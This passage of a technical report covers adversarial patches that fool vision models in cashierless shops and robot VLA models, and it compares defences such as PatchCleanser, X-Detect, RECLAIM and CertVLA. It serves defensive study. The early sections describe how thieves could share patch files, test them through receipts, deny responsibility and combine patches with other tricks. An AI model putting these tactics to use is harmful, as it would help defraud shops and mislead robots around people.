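If r is 1%, 100 thefts would have a 37% chance of producing no public report. With 500 thefts, that chance would be less than 1%. A lack of reports would therefore be stronger evidence against widespread use than against occasional use, but only if shops were looking for patches.

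### What could make patches a bigger threat?

Thieves could lower their preparation costs by sharing patches: one skilled person could design a pattern and distribute the file, and everyone else would pay only for printing. In the earlier example, a user who spent $1 on a print would break even after one successful theft of a $6 item, ignoring the risk of being caught.

Digital receipts could also help thieves test patches. A receipt shows whether the system charged for the patched product, so each visit provides one query. One query per visit is far too slow for a query-based attack like the one on robots, but a group of people could test a few dozen ready-made patterns. Thieves might also deny responsibility by saying that another customer put the sticker there, which is a better excuse than someone has for walking past a scanner with an unscanned item.

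A shared patch may fail in a shop with a different model or camera layout, and a software update could make it useless. Motukuri says that Zippin's models improve with every transaction, though he doesn't say whether this makes them more resistant to attack. Operators can also obtain a widely shared pattern and train their models to recognise it.

Some attackers may have aims other than theft. Na and colleagues describe patches that disrupt stock records, trigger false promotions or damage a competitor's brand. Someone could also leave a patch on a shelf so that other customers receive the wrong bills. Even if the patch rarely worked, staff might have to spend time correcting those bills.

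Cashierless shops have to track people as well as products. AiFi, for example, follows each shopper by locating joints on the body. A patch on clothing might interfere with tracking, and Na and colleagues cite earlier work on patches that hide people from detectors. If a patch made the system lose track of a shopper or confuse two shoppers, the system could identify every product correctly and still charge the wrong person. The shelf and cart experiments didn't test this.

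Unstaffed shops give attackers more opportunity because nobody is there to notice a patch. Amazon says Just Walk Out stores that operate without staff between 9 pm and 7 am increased their sales by an average of 18%, which gives shops a reason to extend their hours. Small businesses are adopting this model too. CBS News' *Henry County's 1st autonomous convenience store opens at The Bridges* describes an independently owned shop that is open 24 hours a day, with no cashiers or barcode scanners.

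Removing weight sensors could matter more. Suppose a patch fools the cameras 70% of the time and the resulting false name passes the weight check 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds in 7% of attempts with the weight check and 70% without it.

Amazon's finding that its camera-only model is as accurate as the older system doesn't rule out such an increase. In ordinary shopping, a better vision model can make up for losing the sensors by making fewer mistakes. An attacker looks for the mistakes that remain, and a weight sensor could catch some of them because a printed pattern doesn't change what a product weighs. Amazon would have to test both systems with deliberately altered packets to find out how much protection the sensors provided.

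## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Defences can stop many patch attacks, but they reduce accuracy, take time or cause false alarms. In trials with a shopping cart, a patch detector caught 92% of successful attacks without a false alarm. But even a very low false-alarm rate could lead a busy shop to suspect far more honest customers than thieves. Another defence is mathematically proven to work, but only for 62% of the images in a standard test and only against patches up to a chosen size. Defences for robots have done well in simulation, but there has been only one small trial on a real robot arm.

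### Training on patches

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with the correct labels. In 2020 it partly protected an agent that explored houses. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which proposes a different defence for object detectors, found that adversarial training was the strongest of the existing methods it compared, but that this training made the detector worse on ordinary images.

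A variant called Ad-YOLO adds "adversarial patch" to the list of things a detector looks for. Hofman and colleagues point out that both approaches work less well on patches that differ from those in the training data. More varied training data helps, although an attacker can still try a style it doesn't include. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compiled 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch, and training existing defences on them raised average precision by about 15 points. The same study found that patches designed to look natural are hard to defend against mainly because they differ from the patches in earlier training sets.

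### Finding and erasing the patch

Other defences leave the model unchanged and clean the image before it reaches the model. *Segment and Complete* trains a second network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, expands the marked area to a full patch shape, and blanks it out.

Jedi looks for areas that contain an unusual amount of information. It measures the entropy of a small window of the image,

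H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of one plain colour has an entropy of 0, and a window that contains all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 8. Optimised patches tend to score highly, so Jedi marks high-entropy areas and fills them in from their surroundings. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it finds 90% of patches on average and reverses up to 94% of successful attacks. But many snack packets are also crowded with colour and print, so a shop might find that Jedi erases its products.

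*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two other signs to find patches. A patch has little to do with the scene around it, and its image quality differs from that of the rest of the picture because someone made it separately. PAD needs no training on patches.

The 2025 benchmark compared these methods on 11 detectors against hiding attacks, which use patches to make a detector miss people. The table shows average precision out of 100, and the third column gives the lowest score for any combination of detector and patch.

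| Defence | Average precision | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| *Segment and Complete* | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |

NutNet, which uses a generative model to find areas unlike normal images, gave detectors the best protection and added little time, but it was only average at locating patches. NAPGuard located them best but protected the detectors slightly less well, so how well a defence locates patches is a poor measure of its value.

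Against printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch would have it roughly face the camera anyway.

These scores also come from attacks that ignore the defence. An adaptive attack takes it into account, for example by adding a loss term that rewards patches the defence fails to mark. *Segment and Complete* tested adaptive attacks on its own method and found little loss of protection, but those in the 2025 benchmark bypassed the method easily. PAD held up much better. The benchmark suggests that defences are harder to bypass if they use complex or random models, or rely on properties that all patches share. However, PAD is too slow to be much use at a till if it takes half a minute per image.

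### How PatchCleanser proves an answer correct

A proof that a defence works would end the contest between attackers and defenders, at least for the attacks the proof covers. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a proof for image classifiers. The method masks every place where a patch could be and compares the classifier's answers, without trying to recognise the patch.

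The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against. If the image is n pixels wide, the patch p pixels wide and the defender can afford k mask positions in each direction, the distance s between positions and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (about 2% of the image's area) and six mask positions in each direction, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits entirely inside another. At least one of the 36 masks therefore covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

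Suppose a thief has put a patch on a bottle of wine so that the classifier labels it as milk. PatchCleanser then works in two rounds:

1. It runs the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Here most copies still show the patch and produce "milk", but the copy whose mask covers the patch produces "wine". Another mask happens to hide the bottle's neck and produces "juice".
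2. It takes each copy that disagreed with the majority and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The "wine" copy no longer contains the patch, so all 36 answers should be "wine", and PatchCleanser returns "wine". The "juice" copy still contains the patch. One of the added masks covers it and changes the answer, so PatchCleanser rejects "juice".

If no minority answer survives the second round, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer.

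The guarantee depends on a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. If F is the classifier, x the image without a patch and y the correct label, the condition is

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁

where multiplying by a mask blanks out the pixels under it. If this holds, no patch within the size limit can change the final answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence. The 36 first-round answers can't all be wrong, because one mask removes the patch. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the added masks removes the patch and restores the correct label. And if the correct label is in the minority, the copy without the patch will survive, so PatchCleanser never falls back on a wrong majority.

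The defender can check the condition on a labelled test image by trying all 666 combinations of masks. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, the condition held for 62.1% of images when the patch covered 2% of the image, up from 26.0% for the best earlier method. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of classifier without it. On a test with only ten kinds of object, the condition held for 96.4% of images.

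It was slower, taking 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. The fastest version took 79 milliseconds, but its larger masks hid more of each object and reduced the guaranteed share to 44.3%.

The size limit is a more serious problem outside the laboratory. By the pinhole rule, a patch covers four times as much of the image when the camera is half as far away, so a customer can exceed the limit by holding a product closer. If the defender allows for a patch half as wide as the image, the guaranteed share drops to 20.5%. Splitting a patch in two also lowers the guaranteed share, which was 63.2% for one patch of 2% and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each on a sample of 500 images.

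Nobody appears to have computed the guaranteed share for groceries, and it could be low for products that look alike. If two flavours of yoghurt differ only in one word on the lid, the condition fails when a mask covers that word.

The method also labels one object per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, but it still doesn't count how many of each product are in the basket. Certified defences for detectors exist, but according to the 2025 benchmark they also depend on assumptions about the size and number of patches.

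### X-Detect, a second opinion for the shopping cart

Hofman and colleagues built X-Detect for the smart cart they had fooled with their patches. X-Detect identifies the product in two other ways and raises an alarm if the result differs from the cart's identification.

One part of the defence cuts the product out of the background and looks for key points, which are small distinctive details such as the corner of a letter. It compares these with ten reference pictures of each product, then identifies the product by a vote among the seven pictures with the most matching points. A patch designed to raise a detector's class score is unlikely to contain the key points of a milk carton.

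The other part alters the whole scene. It blurs, sharpens and darkens the image, adds noise and slightly changes its style, then runs the cart's detector on every version. It chooses the product c with the highest value of

Σ_m P(c | m(s))

where m(s) is the scene s after alteration m, and P is the detector's probability. If the alterations weaken the patch more than they obscure the bottle, "wine" collects more probability in total than "milk".

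The team combined the two parts in two ways. The voting version adds up their probabilities. To save time, the two-step version tests the altered scenes first and checks the extracted object only if that test raises an alarm. The table shows results for printed patches on products in the cart. The first pair of columns covers white-box attacks, and the second covers patches used on detectors the attacker knew nothing about. The team tested only patches that had already fooled the cart's detector.

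| Method | Caught, white-box | False alarms | Caught, unknown detector | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| X-Detect, extracted object only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| X-Detect, altered scenes only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| X-Detect, voting | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| X-Detect, two-step | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |

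Neither part would be usable in a shop by itself, since the one that catches more patches also flags almost a third of honest purchases. Combining them works because they tend to make mistakes on different products. If their false alarms were independent, both parts would wrongly flag about 2% of honest purchases (0.30 × 0.07). In the white-box test, the two-step version flagged none.

Hofman and colleagues claim a false-alarm rate of 0% in their abstract, but the last column shows 2% to 4% with other detectors. X-Detect adds about 0.4 seconds per video, which a customer would hardly notice. Ad-YOLO and *Segment and Complete* probably did poorly because the patches were unfamiliar, since both did much better in the 2025 benchmark.

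### Did a capable attacker try to beat X-Detect?

The team also designed three adaptive attacks. One optimised the patch to match the key points of the cheap product, another included X-Detect's image alterations in the optimisation, and the third did both. With X-Detect's real settings, the optimisation never produced a patch that both fooled the cart's detector and evaded X-Detect. The team then relaxed some of the settings and obtained patches that fooled the cart's detector in 99%, 89% and 53% of cases for the three attacks respectively. The two combined versions of X-Detect caught 90% to 96% of them.

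Hofman and colleagues go too far in concluding that evading X-Detect is impossible, because their optimiser may have failed by searching badly rather than because no solution exists. The number of matching key points changes in whole-number jumps, so its gradient may give the optimiser little guidance. An attacker could instead use a gradient-free search, like the one Han and colleagues used against robots. Still, the drop to 53% suggests that beating both parts together is difficult.

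A thief might have more success with a cruder attack, such as covering most of the wine bottle with a sharp photograph of a milk carton. The photograph would supply a milk carton's key points, and if the cart's detector also reported milk, X-Detect would find no disagreement. The team didn't test this. A scale or an attentive cashier would be more likely to catch it.

### Few thieves, many alarms

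Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If N baskets include A attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

A · d / [ A · d + (N − A) · f ]

If 10 of 100,000 baskets involve an attack, a detector that catches 92% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 9 thieves and about 1,000 honest customers. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are then genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

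X-Detect's white-box trial was too small to show a false-alarm rate that low. It used as many honest videos as videos with patches, so about 1,700. As with the printed vehicle decals, zero events in n independent trials still allow a true rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 0.18% for 1,700 videos. At that rate, the example would have about 176 wrongly suspected customers for 9 thieves. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 11,000 would take about 33,000 honest videos without an alarm.

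The real uncertainty is larger, because the videos showed only 20 products and so were not independent. Each video showed only one item, and if the rate were 0.18% per item, a basket of 20 items would trigger a false alarm 3.5% of the time.

A thousand false alarms would be a disaster if the shop accused each customer of theft, but would take only a few seconds each if it asked them to scan the item again. X-Detect can show staff the matching key points and altered images behind an alarm, which should help them dismiss false ones. Hofman and colleagues recommend the two-step version for retailers that put customers' experience first, and the voting version or the extracted-object test for those that care most about revenue. They add that a thief who keeps stealing becomes easier to catch. If attempts were independent, a detector that catches 92% of thefts would miss two in a row only 0.6%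 of the time, but a patch that has worked once on a product will probably work again.

### Protecting robots

Unlike an automated checkout, a robot can't ask a customer to scan an item again, and it needs a new action several times a second. Wu and colleagues' recovery adapter, which takes over after an attack has begun, loses most of its benefit within two seconds. Other defences try to stop the patch from affecting the robot's actions at all.

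Xu and colleagues, who made patches that distort a VLA model's image embeddings, also retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to resist them. They minimised

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the retrained one, v is a clean image and v′ is the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's normal output, and the second teaches it to produce that output when a patch is in view. During training, the team kept updating the patch and started a new one every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder wouldn't learn to resist just one pattern. The retrained encoder replaces the old one, so the defence adds no steps when the robot is working.

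*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses its attention to find the patch. The program searches for areas that hold the model's attention for a long time, discounting the area where the robot's arm should be. It then tries up to nine edits on each suspicious area, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that make the model more certain of its next action and that most reduce the area's share of attention, measured as (m₀ − m)/m₀, where m₀ is the share before the edit and m the share after. The program keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps, then searches again.

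Both teams tested OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks with patches of the same size. The table shows success rates with and without each defence.

| Attack | Retrained encoder | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% → 73.3% | 68.8% → 67.5% |
| Xu and colleagues' embedding attack | 0% → 34.2% | 3.3% → 53.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' action discrepancy attack (2024) | 2.6% → 21.7% | 0% → 52.9% |
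| Wang and colleagues' position-aware attack (2024) | 2.6% → 38.6% | 8.8% → 38.3% |

RECLAIM did better against two of the three attacks, although the teams placed their patches differently. With the retrained encoder, the model still failed 91.2% of the Long tasks under Xu's attack. The encoder's clearest success was against random patches, which had cut the original model's success rate to 53.3% but did almost no harm after retraining.

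On clean images, RECLAIM reduced success more on the Long tasks than on average, from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only four runs in 20, but Zhu and colleagues also found losses of 25 percentage points on these tasks when a harmless patch was in view, in 60 runs for each of two patches. Mean time per step rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds, but this average obscures the search for a new edit, which takes almost six seconds every 20 steps. A real arm holding a full cup would have to stop during that search, which isn't a problem in a simulator.

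RECLAIM also did little for another model, NORA, whose success rate under attack rose from 37.1% to 40.1%. Zhu and colleagues made all their patches before the tests and didn't adapt them to the defence. An adaptive attacker might try to make a patch that disturbs the robot without holding the model's attention.

### A certificate for robot actions

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapt PatchCleanser's masks to robots. PatchCleanser can require identical labels, but a robot's movements are continuous and change slightly whenever a mask hides something. CertVLA therefore accepts the action Aᵢ, computed with mask i, only if every second mask j leaves it nearly unchanged:

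d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the action with both masks, d is the distance between the two actions, and Qᵢⱼ measures how much that pair of masks normally changes the action in clean runs. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so an accepted action is always close to one that the patch could not have influenced. A run is certified only if every action in it passes.

The multiplier τ sets how strict the test is. Lu and colleagues chose it so that at least half of the runs without an attack would pass. Up to half of those runs may therefore go uncertified, so a missing certificate would be useless for detecting attacks. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task, since the model may act badly with part of its view hidden.

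In simulation, π0.5 defended with CertVLA completed 90.8% of its tasks under patch attacks, and 76.5% were both completed and certified. Against altered object textures, OpenVLA-OFT completed 78.0% of its tasks overall, but only 40% of the Long tasks.

Lu and colleagues also ran the only physical test of these three defences. A real robot arm controlled by π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes had a certificate. With only ten trials, the change from 4 to 6 could easily be chance.

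With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, CertVLA must run the model at least 66 times to certify one decision, and thousands of times in the worst case. Like PatchCleanser's, its guarantee only covers patches up to a certain size in the image. A patch may exceed that limit when a camera on the robot's wrist moves closer to it.

### Do more cameras and other sensors help?

All these defences start from camera images that contain the patch. A second camera might view the object from an angle that hides or distorts the patch. Xu and colleagues' patches worked less well on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 than on OpenVLA. They suggest that a second camera view may be the reason, but the models differ in other ways too.

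The benefit of a second camera view depends on how often both views fail together. If a patch fools each of two cameras 70% of the time, it fools both 49% of the time when the failures are independent, and 70% of the time when they always coincide. Cameras that feed the same model will probably share many failures.

Attackers can also design attacks for several views or sensors at once, as Liu, Lin and colleagues did for a robot's two cameras and *CDUPatch* did for visible and infrared light. The repeated patterns that mislead stereo cameras even depend on the comparison between views.

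A sensor that measures something other than appearance, such as a scale, is harder to fool with the same attack. But a thief could combine a patch with another trick, such as leaving an object of similar weight on the shelf. The shelf and cart trials didn't test this combination.

More checks can also mean more false alarms. If a shop reacts whenever any of four independent checks finds a mismatch with the bill, and each wrongly flags about 1% of honest purchases, it will question about 3.9% of them. If it reacts only when all four find a mismatch, false alarms almost disappear, but a thief needs to fool only one check.
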